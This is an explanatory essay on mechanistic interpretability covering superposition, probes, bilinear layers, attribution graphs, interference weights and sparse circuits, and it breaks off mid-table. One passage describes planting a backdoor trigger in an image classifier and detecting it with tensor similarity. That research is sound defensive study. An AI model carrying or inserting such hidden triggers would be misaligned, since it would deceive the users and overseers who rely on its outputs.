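A vision model might detect a car by combining "wheels at the bottom of the image" with "windows at the top", an example from *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*. One neuron can compute one such AND. But with 1,000 features, computing the AND of every pair this way would take 499,500 neurons.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show that one layer can compute the AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons if only a few features are active at a time. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are present. A single neuron reveals little about any particular pair, but averaging over all the neurons whose subsets contain both features gives their AND. The other features in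 those subsets differ from neuron to neuron, so their influence mostly averages out.

Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, and each neuron has a 1 in 20 chance of reading any given one of 1,000 features. About 25 neurons then read both features in any given pair. If four features are present, the average reading for a pair is about 1.10 when both of its features are present, 0.15 when one is, and 0.01 when neither is. These values are easy to tell apart, even though the layer has only one neuron for every 50 pairs.

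Hänni and colleagues prove that this works for every pair and every sufficiently sparse input, to within a chosen error $\varepsilon$. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the required width grows like $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$ for $m$ features. This is far smaller than the number of pairs when $m$ is very large, but the eighth power makes it large at realistic sizes. With natural logarithms, a constant of 1 and an error of 0.1, the formula gives a width smaller than the number of pairs only above about 400,000 features. The theorem's guarantee is stricter than a real network needs, so a layer that tolerates occasional mistakes could be much narrower.

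The bound also assumes that each input feature has its own coordinate. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the width has to grow like $\sqrt{m}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. When layers are chained together, small errors in one layer become larger errors in the next. Hänni and colleagues handle this by alternating AND layers with layers that push each feature's reading back toward 0 or 1. With at most $s$ features active at every stage, a network of width about $m^{2/3}s^2$ can then run a deep logical circuit of width $m$, failing on a negligible fraction of inputs.

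### How far can this go?

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, use a counting argument to prove a lower bound on the number of neurons needed to compute many ANDs. If the same architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of 100,000 ANDs chosen from the 499,500 pairs, each list needs its own setting of the weights. Distinguishing all the possible lists takes about 1.9 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is about 235,000 weights, or a square matrix with about 485 rows. In general, computing $m'$ ANDs takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ neurons, even if the network is allowed some errors. The paper also gives an error-free construction that comes close to this bound, with about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons.

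A layer of $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ new features, although the number it can store grows exponentially with $n$. Much of the earlier discussion of superposition was about storage, which made networks seem able to compute more features than they can.

Hänni and colleagues' first construction uses fewer neurons than this lower bound allows. The two results are compatible because that construction always computes every pair, so its weights don't need to specify which pairs matter. That information is in the read-off vectors, which aren't included in the neuron count. Adler and Shavit require the outputs to be in superposition as well, which is closer to the situation inside a real network.

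These results depend heavily on sparsity. Adler and Shavit's construction assumes a small, fixed number of active features, and extending it to $v$ active features multiplies the required network size by up to about $v\,2^v\log m$. With 30 active features, a plausible number for one token in a language model, $v\,2^v$ is about 32 billion. The $s^2$ factor in the other construction is much smaller, at 900. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether most features in real networks are sparse, and their theory covers only features that are either present or absent.

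It's also unclear how often training finds such circuits. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND* describes a small network that learned to compute all the pairwise ANDs, but its circuit was dense, with every neuron contributing to every output. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies the same task, notes that its model is far from the theoretical limits because it restricts neurons but not parameters. Adler and Shavit report that one of their mechanisms, which routes inputs through shared channels, later appeared in small trained networks. Bhagat and colleagues argued in 2025 that a different toy model was probably not computing in superposition. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that changing the training loss likely makes it do so.

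There is even less evidence from real language models. In GPT-2 small, slightly changing an activation vector often barely affects the output. Error-correcting layers would have this effect, but Hänni and colleagues call it weak evidence of error correction.

### Why can probes read XORs?

In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Sam Marks (2024) tried to disprove a claim that linear probes can read the XOR of two features even when the model has no apparent use for it. The experiments supported the claim instead. Marks gave LLaMA-2-13B statements such as "Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", half beginning with "Alice" and half with "Bob", and trained probes on the activations at the final period. The probes detected with near-perfect accuracy whether a statement met exactly one of two conditions, beginning with "Alice" or containing "not". Marks got the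 same result with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

If the two features simply added, a linear probe could not fully recover their XOR. The four combinations would form a parallelogram in activation space, with the two cases where XOR is true at opposite corners. No flat boundary separates those corners from the other two, so the probe could get at most three of the four cases right (75 per cent).

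An interaction changes the geometry. Apply the four-term formula to whole activation vectors:

$$h_{\text{both}} - h_{\text{first}} - h_{\text{second}} + h_{\text{neither}}.$$

When this vector is zero, the corners form a parallelogram. When it points out of the parallelogram's plane, they form a tetrahedron, and a flat boundary can then separate any set of corners from the rest. AND, OR and XOR become readable together, since XOR equals $a + b - 2\,(a \text{ AND } b)$. The probes therefore show that "Alice" and "not" interact somewhere earlier in the network, consistently enough for a probe to pick up, but not that the model computes XOR. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND* gives essentially this explanation, that a circuit learned for one logical function makes the others readable too.

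The interaction could have several sources. One commenter on Marks's post suggested that features interfere with each other's computation. For example, if some attention heads help to move both "Alice" and "not", each feature will arrive in a slightly different form when the other is present. Marks leaned toward the view that the model computes many useful features that each correlate slightly with the combination, and the probe adds them up. Some XORs may also be useful to the model, since "not" reverses the truth of a statement.

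Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of features readable, which suggests that no learning is needed. The readout for a pair adds the activations of neurons in which the two features' weights have the same sign and subtracts the activations of those in which the signs differ. With standard normal weights and both features present, the average activation is about 0.80 in the same-sign neurons and 0.33 in the others. With only one feature present, it is about 0.40 in both groups, so they cancel on average.

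Two tests count against the simplest version of that idea. When Marks shuffled LLaMA's weights, "Alice" and "not" remained readable, but the XOR probe's accuracy fell to the 75 per cent baseline. Another commenter passed artificial features through ten random ReLU layers and could read XORs only when the input contained many copies of each feature. These tests don't contradict the theorem, which requires wide layers and few active features, but they suggest that chance alone wasn't enough to make XORs readable in LLaMA.

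The word "arbitrary" in the original claim also looks too strong. A commenter using a different model combined the Alice label with the sentiment of Amazon reviews and reported, as a preliminary result, that probes scored above 90 per cent on each feature but no more than 75 per cent on their XOR. In the small model Pythia-70m, probes beat 75 per cent only in the last layer and at a single checkpoint, step 16,000 of training. A proof in the same discussion rules out the most extreme version of the claim, that every XOR of any number of features is readable. This would require at least $2^{n/2}$ dimensions for $n$ features, so it could hold for at most 24 features in LLaMA-2-13B, which has 5,120 dimensions.

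Readable XORs can make probes fail on new data. Suppose a probe for $a$ is trained on data in which $b$ is always absent. On that data, $a$ and $a$ XOR $b$ are identical, so the probe may learn an equal mixture of the two. If it does, its accuracy falls to 50 per cent when $b$ is present, because the XOR part reverses. In practice probes often do better, probably because the XOR signal is weaker. In Marks's data, "not" and "Alice" lined up with the first and third largest directions of variation, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

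A probe can find a feature that the model cannot use. The probe needs only some boundary between inputs that have the feature and inputs that don't, however narrow the gap. Hänni and colleagues prove that the next MLP layer cannot always combine features that meet only this standard, and they warn that SAEs may find many features that the model never uses.

### Removing the gate

Thresholds and sigmoids make an MLP layer hard to analyze from its weights, because a neuron's behavior depends on which side of the threshold each input falls. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, study networks that do without them. They keep the two readings of a gated neuron but drop the nonlinear function, so that each neuron computes a plain product:

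$$(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x) = x^\top (w v^\top)\, x.$$

This resembles the query–key score in attention, except that the same vector appears on both sides. Any output of the layer is a weighted sum over neurons. If neuron $a$ contributes to it with weight $u_a$, the output is

$$x^\top B\,x, \qquad B = \sum_a u_a\, w_a v_a^\top.$$

Since $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$ are equal, only the sum of $B_{12}$ and $B_{21}$ affects the output. Replacing $B$ with its symmetric part, $\tfrac12(B + B^\top)$, therefore leaves the output unchanged.

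In this form, we can compute interactions directly from the weights. If two features have directions $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ and strengths $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_j$, the four-term formula gives their interaction as exactly $2\,\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\phi_i^\top B\,\phi_j$. This doesn't depend on any other feature, whereas in a ReLU layer a third feature can switch an interaction between two others on or off. A single bilinear layer therefore has no interactions of order three or higher. Stacking bilinear layers reintroduces higher-order interactions because each layer doubles the degree of the polynomial.

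A language model's dictionary may have thousands of features, so listing every pair is still impractical. Pearce and colleagues therefore break the symmetric $B$ into eigenvectors $e_k$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_k$:

$$x^\top B\,x = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(e_k\cdot x)^2.$$

The product $x_1x_2$ is the smallest example. Its matrix and the symmetric part are

$$B = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tfrac12(B+B^\top) = \begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

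The eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue ½, and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue −½. Substituting them gives

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

If only $x_1$ is 1, the two terms are ¼ and −¼, and they cancel. If both inputs are 1, the terms are 1 and 0. So an AND appears in the weights as two eigenvectors with opposite eigenvalues, whose terms cancel unless both inputs are present. The eigenvectors don't interact with each other, but each one mixes $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the squares still contain the interaction between the inputs.

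Squares also ignore signs. A bilinear layer gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$ unless it has biases, which add linear terms.

### Digits, mazes and "not good"

Pearce and colleagues first trained a one-layer bilinear network to recognize handwritten digits. For each digit, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were large, and discarding all but a handful reduced accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detect the top horizontal stroke in different positions, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit. In clothing images, the top eigenvectors detect edges such as the gap between trouser legs.

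The strongest eigenvectors were also stable across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, whereas SAEs trained twice on the same network overlap poorly. But the eigenvectors formed clean pictures only when noise was added to the training images. Without it, they concentrated on stray pixels near the border. Pearce and colleagues used those pixels to construct, directly from the weights, a pattern that makes the network misclassify images as a chosen digit, which is good evidence that the eigenvectors describe something the network uses.

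Their language example comes from a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One SAE feature at the output of an MLP layer is active on words like "not" and makes "good", "safe" or "nice" more likely to come next. In the layer's weights, this feature depends on products of negation features with features for negative sentiment. Neither group has much effect without the other. The feature's matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, which are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, like the pair in the $x_1x_2$ example. The two eigenvectors alone predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active.

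Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. They also found that, in three language models, two eigenvectors were enough to predict most SAE features with a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active. A correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44 per cent of the variance unexplained. The result also depends heavily on the SAE. In one test, training an SAE 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error barely changed.

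*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) extended the method to agents that play simple video games. The bilinear agents performed about as well as ReLU agents, and sometimes better. In a maze game, keeping only two "eigenfilters" for each output channel preserved full performance, but this removes nothing, because each channel in these agents is a single product of two filters and so has at most two nonzero eigenvalues. More informatively, the agent still solved nearly every maze when the researchers kept just one eigenvector per action in the final layer.

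### Comparing whole networks

The same algebra extends beyond single layers, because replacing the softmax in attention with a product of two linear attention patterns turns a transformer into one large polynomial. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses this polynomial form to measure the similarity of two networks from their weights alone.

Comparing the weights number by number doesn't work, because two networks can compute the same function with very different weights. For example, a network that multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ and one that subtracts the two squares above are identical in behavior. Comparing outputs on test data avoids this but misses anything the data doesn't trigger. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues instead take the cosine between the two functions over random Gaussian inputs:

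$$\mathrm{sim}(f,g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x)\cdot g(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x)\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert g(x)\rVert^2}}.$$

For polynomials, one can compute these averages exactly from the weights, layer by layer, without sampling inputs. The result is 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other.

They tested this tensor similarity on a backdoor. They trained a bilinear classifier on photographs of house numbers, then continued training with a small black diamond added to 10 per cent of the images, all of which were labeled "9". The trigger then worked 96 per cent of the time, and accuracy on clean test images was 81 per cent. To test whether a measure detected the change, they calculated the average similarity between checkpoints from the same stage, before or after the attack, and subtracted the average similarity between checkpoints from different stages. The gap was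 0.09 for outputs on clean images, 0.15 for raw weights and 0.24 for tensor similarity. Restricting tensor similarity to the part of the function that produces the "9" output increased the gap to 0.43. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave a larger gap, 0.62, but requires already knowing the trigger.

A gap of 0.24 means little unless harmless training produces a smaller one. A related experiment partly addresses this: the "9" part of the function stayed in the same group when the researchers continued training on the same data, but changed sharply when they removed all the 9s. The method still needs a clean earlier version of the network for comparison. Because Gaussian noise looks nothing like photographs, some of the differences the method detects may also never matter in use. The largest network tested so far was a two-layer transformer, where the method distinguished stages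 of training that other measures did not.

### Most deployed models are not bilinear

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their method excludes most leading architectures. The usual reply is that developers would lose little by switching to bilinear layers, because a SwiGLU layer is a bilinear layer with one extra function. Pearce and colleagues compared the two in a model with about 30 million parameters. After equal training on the same data, the bilinear version had a loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU version 1.321, and SwiGLU needed 6 per cent less data to match the bilinear result. With equal training time, the difference in loss shrank to 0.001 because the bilinear layers ran faster.

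They also converted an existing model, TinyLlama-1.1B, by gradually flattening its Swish function into a straight line over 120 million tokens and then training on another 280 million. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same text without the change. That gap is modest for a short conversion, and it was still closing. But nobody has shown that it stays small in a model hundreds of times larger, and a developer competing on performance has little reason to accept even a slightly worse model.

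The close relationship is less helpful for explaining a SwiGLU model as it stands. One can split the gate exactly into two parts:

$$z\,\sigma(z) = \frac{z}{2} + \frac{z}{2}\tanh\frac{z}{2}.$$

With only the first part, the neuron would be bilinear, and eigenvectors could describe it. The second part is small when $z$ is near zero, but about as large as the first when the gate is strongly open or closed. An analysis that ignored the second part would treat every gate as half open, whatever the value of $z$.

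Converting the model avoids that error but produces a different network. Findings about the converted TinyLlama apply to the original only if the conversion preserved the mechanism being studied, and a similar loss doesn't guarantee that. Researchers can't use tensor similarity to check this either, because the original isn't a polynomial.

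## Which connections between features does a network use?

Explaining how features in different layers connect takes more than knowing how one MLP layer combines its inputs. A large transcoder can realistically have ten million features, which form about 50 trillion pairs, so researchers need a way to find the pairs that matter. They represent these connections in two ways. An attribution graph shows which features contributed to which others on a single prompt. A virtual weight is the direct connection strength between two features, and it stays the same on every prompt.

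The two are closely related. As *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reported, circuits built from transcoders split into a part that depends on the input and a part that doesn't. In the simplest case, a source feature $s$ contributes

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

to a target feature $t$, where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ on the present prompt and $w_{s\to t}$ is a fixed weight.

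### One prompt at a time

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) drew attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller 18-layer model. They replaced the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs. The largest replacement for the smaller model, run on its own, chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To match the original exactly on a given prompt, they added the transcoder's errors back in as "error nodes" and froze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original run.

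Freezing makes the input to each feature a sum of its incoming edges, so the feature's own threshold is the only nonlinear step left. Features can still interact at that threshold, and the edges don't show it. For example, edges of 0.9 and 0.4 form an AND if the threshold is 1 and simply add if it is 0.3, but the graph has the same two arrows in both cases.

Addition problems show why a model needs features for combinations. A feature that adds a separate contribution from each number and applies a threshold to the sum can't detect "the total is 5". Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together equal its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so if it is active on the first two problems, it must also be active on at least one of the others. In the graph for 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found intermediate features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. One path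 used these features to get the last digit, while other paths estimated the size of the total. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" changed only the last digit of the model's answer, from 95 to 98.

Even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of edges. Pruning usually removes about 90% of the nodes and lowers the share of the behavior the graph explains by about 20%. One graph for an acronym prompt had 55 nodes after default pruning, few enough to read in full.

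### What freezing hides

Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph correctly traces the prediction back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". That step is part of the frozen attention pattern. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph links the answer "B" to features for text following "(B)" but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases where the important computation happens in attention.

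By default, the graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognizes a name. Explaining why the model answers a question about a famous person requires knowing what suppressed these features.

To test the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model and measured the effects on later features. The size of these effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs assigned. They also compared the effects of making the same changes in the frozen model and the original. The effects pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew over further layers. They suspect that the missing normalization explains why the sizes of the effects differed so much. Attribution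 graphs are therefore good sources of hypotheses about nearby steps but less reliable over long chains.

### A transcoder that invents an interaction

A transcoder can also match a layer's outputs while computing them differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a network that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each:

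$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Each output depends on only one input, so the inputs don't interact. When the training inputs were random, the transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons.

Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, recur in 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that was active on $p$ and wrote $p$ as its output:

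$$p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b).$$

This happens because the sparsity penalty favors the memorized version of $p$, which needs only one active feature, over a faithful account, which needs three. The original network does not treat $p$ specially.

If we set $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$ for illustration, this feature is a three-way AND. On $p$ it correctly gives 1 for each of the first three outputs. But if the first input drops to 0.5, the true outputs are 0.5, 1 and 1, while the memorized feature gives 0.5 for all three. Someone tracing the circuit would report a three-way interaction that the network doesn't have, and they couldn't detect the mistake from the reconstruction error on the training data, which would be low.

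To fix this, Olah proposes training the transcoder to match both the layer's outputs and how those outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. This removed the memorized feature, although some other features remained slightly wrong. Olah describes the work as very preliminary, and it doesn't measure how often transcoders memorize this way in real language models. However, the repeated text that can lead to such memorization is common in the models' training data.

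Cross-layer transcoders can also distort circuits by rewriting a computation with several steps as a sum of one-step computations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) found this in a toy model built from logical functions, and Ameisen and colleagues had earlier seen a possible case. For a prompt about Copenhagen, an ordinary transcoder gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. The collapsed graph is easier to read but hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other.

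### Connections that hold for every prompt

A virtual weight follows directly from how features use the residual stream. A source feature with strength $a$ adds $a\,d_s$ to the stream, where $d_s$ is its decoder direction. A later feature reads the stream along its encoder direction $e_t$, so it receives

$$e_t^\top (a\,d_s) = a\,(e_t^\top d_s).$$

The virtual weight is $e_t^\top d_s$. If the columns of a matrix $D$ are the decoder directions and the rows of $E$ are the encoder directions, the product $V = ED$ contains every virtual weight between the two sets of features. When an attention head carries the information, the head's matrix $W_{OV}$ goes between $E$ and $D$, giving $E\,W_{OV}\,D$, and the attention pattern scales the result on each prompt.

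The trouble is that the stream has fewer dimensions than there are features. Suppose a two-dimensional stream has to pass on three features, "French", "Java code" and "chess", each to a matching feature in a later layer. Let their directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), both for writing and for reading. Then

$$V = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.6\\0&1&0.8\\0.6&0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The network needs only the 1s on the diagonal, but any mention of chess now also sends 0.8 to the later feature for Java code. No choice of directions can fix this completely, because a matrix product that passes through two dimensions has rank 2 at most, and the ideal matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, has rank 3. The network must either drop a feature or have some unwanted connections.

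A threshold of 0.9 on the later code feature would block the signal from chess alone, but in a text about a chess program written in Java the feature would still receive 1.8 instead of 1.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, compare two definitions of interference. One treats it as the difference between a network's weights and the weights it would have if it had enough room. The other counts a weight as interference if removing it leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it. When they trained the same toy network twice, only the useful weights agreed between the two runs. In a more realistic toy network, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights wouldn't separate them.

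Ameisen and colleagues tried multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together. For a feature that makes the model name a game, this removed many puzzling connections and kept sensible ones, such as a link to a feature for ultimate frisbee. But the correction is biased against inhibitory connections. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the correction makes their connection seem unimportant even when it matters.

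### Every connection in a tiny model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured interference in a trained transformer small enough that they could write out all its virtual weights. It has one layer, four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream and about 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalization, which keeps the products of matrices exact. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features, plus a correction for the transcoder's errors, and expanded the model into six families of connections between tokens, positions, features and output logits.

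| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to output | 21.0 million |
| Current token or position to feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature to output | 16.8 million |
| Attended token or position to output | 83.9 million |
| Attended token or position to feature | 83.9 million |
| Pair of tokens or positions to attention score | 104.9 million |

There are about 331 million weights in total, over 100 times the number of parameters. Training could not have set them all independently, so many must be by-products of others.

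Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities. For a weight $w$ from a source with strength $s$ to output token $j$, the formula is

$$\tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to that token. A large weight can therefore be ineffective if it promotes a token that the rest of the model has already ruled out. With $s = 1$, a weight of 2 toward a token with probability 0.0001 scores 0.0002. A weight of 0.5 toward a token with probability 0.3 scores 0.026, about 130 times as much.

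Unlike effectiveness, helpfulness indicates whether a weight improves the predictions. Turner and colleagues define it as the average increase in loss when they remove the weight. If the loss falls instead, the weight is harmful.

Their main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead puts "T" first and "E" second, both plausible continuations.

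The model still predicts "E" correctly because it adds the scores from three paths. The direct path scores "Mrs" highest, the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION", but all three give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total.

A large weight can also mislead when another path through the network cancels its effect. One feature is active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text. These inputs have little net effect because position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. The weights with the most effect are negative ones from other kinds of white space. Attention brings similar evidence of code to line breaks and other white space, and the negative weights keep the feature from activating on the other white space. For other features, such as one for Chinese text, the largest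 weights are the ones a reader would expect.

In all six families, nearly all of the weights with the largest effects are helpful, and the most helpful weight has at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Weights with mid-sized effects are a mix of helpful and harmful.

Many weights have almost no effect. Removing the least effective 70 per cent raised the loss on new text by about 0.01 nats, so the probability of the correct token fell by roughly 1 per cent on average. Removing 85 per cent raised the loss by about 0.07 nats. The model performed much worse with only 1 per cent of the weights left, which is about as many as the original has parameters.

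A better ranking probably wouldn't make the list short. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent had positive average helpfulness, though pure noise would also come out positive about half the time. The share whose helpfulness was statistically distinguishable from zero was still in the tens of per cent, which means tens of millions of weights for a one-layer model. Many of those effects are tiny, so it may be fairer to count only the weights that supply most of the total benefit. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43 per cent of the weights (about 8 million) supply 90 per cent of it, and 13.6 per cent (about 45 million) supply 99 per cent. Both counts exceed the original 2.9 million parameters. The estimates add up the effects of removing one weight at a time, so they ignore interactions between weights.

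### Training a model to have few connections

If interference comes from squeezing many connections through a few dimensions, one could train a network that has few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

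"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" (Gao et al., 2025) studied transformers trained so that most of their weights are zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark, it searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task when the activations outside that part were replaced with their averages. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

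The circuit for closing a quotation has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. These two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Other circuits are less isolated from the rest of the model. In one that counts nested brackets, the main channels have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they could have traced it without examples of the task.

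The bracket circuit also led to correct predictions about the unpruned model. The circuit measures nesting by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close too many brackets, and that a very long list would dilute the signal and make it close too few. The model made both errors. These successful predictions are better evidence for the circuit than its small size, because the method that found the circuit was designed to make it small.

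*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) shows that a circuit's size can be misleading. Drori reproduced the smaller circuits on two of three language tasks, with a weaker result on the third, and then tested a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". There is no reason for the full model to contain a circuit for the nonsense task, so pruning must have assembled one from available parts.

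In another of Drori's tasks, the model had to choose a pronoun that matched the first of two names. All the pruning examples paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Many pruned circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender, though the full model was right on 81 per cent of those prompts. Drori attributes the problem to the pruning method, not sparse training, and notes that setting removed activations to zero, rather than to their averages as Gao and colleagues did, may have made it worse.

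Sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, then tested the rule on new text by switching the weight on only where the rule applied. In two sparse models, only about 15 and 10 per cent of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models.

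Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. If the total number of parameters stays fixed, making a model sparser simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. Adding parameters while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed simplifies the circuits and improves the predictions. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. In November 2026 Barez and colleagues still listed that limit and the extra computation as unsolved problems. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

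Gao and colleagues also gave the sparse models a dense table recording which token tends to follow which, so that the sparse weights wouldn't have to memorize it. The sparse circuits leave out direct connections from one token to the next, the family in which Turner and colleagues found "IN" and "utions".

### Is there a short list in ordinary models?

It is probably possible to identify the connections a network uses for a narrow task. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix of an ordinary model as a product of two sparse ones, $W \approx AB$, so each unit between $A$ and $B$ reads from a few dimensions and writes to a few. On tasks such as working out which name a sentence refers to, the method needed fewer connections than transcoders to reproduce the behavior, in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. In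 the larger models, the researchers replaced only one matrix at a time. In GPT-2 small, the method also worked for all the attention and MLP matrices at once, after some further training of the nonzero entries.

Gao and colleagues tested more directly whether sparse circuits resemble ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. Editing a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The two models therefore seem to share some signals, but the experiment doesn't establish that the connections between those signals are the same in both.

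Nobody has found a short list of connections that explains everything an ordinary model does, and Turner and colleagues' results suggest that removing interference won't be enough to produce one. They think the choice of units may be the reason. Suppose 1,000 tokens end words and 1,000 others begin them. The rule that a new word follows a finished one takes a million weights if it is written token by token, and all of them are helpful. With one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", the rule takes one connection between the units and 2,000 linking tokens to them. A short list for a whole model would need many such units, which are still conjectural.

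## How do pairs of features decide where attention goes?

An attribution graph can trace the answer "Sally" back to an earlier "Sally", but it treats the attention pattern linking the two as fixed, so it can't explain why the model attended to the earlier one. Explaining that requires starting from the attention scores, each of which depends on features at two positions.

### Multiplying out a score

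Suppose an attention head at position $t$ computes a score for position $s$. Write the residual stream vector at $t$ (the query side) as $x_t = \sum_i a_i\phi_i$ and the one at $s$ (the key side) as $x_s = \sum_j b_j\phi_j$. The score is linear in each vector, so the two sums multiply out:

$$\frac{x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_s}{\sqrt d} = \sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\,g_{ij}, \qquad g_{ij} = \frac{\phi_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,\phi_j}{\sqrt d}.$$

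Here $d$ is the number of dimensions in the head's queries and keys. The coefficient $g_{ij}$ is a virtual weight, so only the strengths $a_i$ and $b_j$ change from prompt to prompt. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives this expansion for SAE features, with extra terms for the constant vector that an SAE adds to its reconstructions.

For example, suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and her neighbor Bob and ends with the word "Aunt". One head has these invented coefficients:

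| | Key: follows "Aunt" | Key: is a first name |
|---|---|---|
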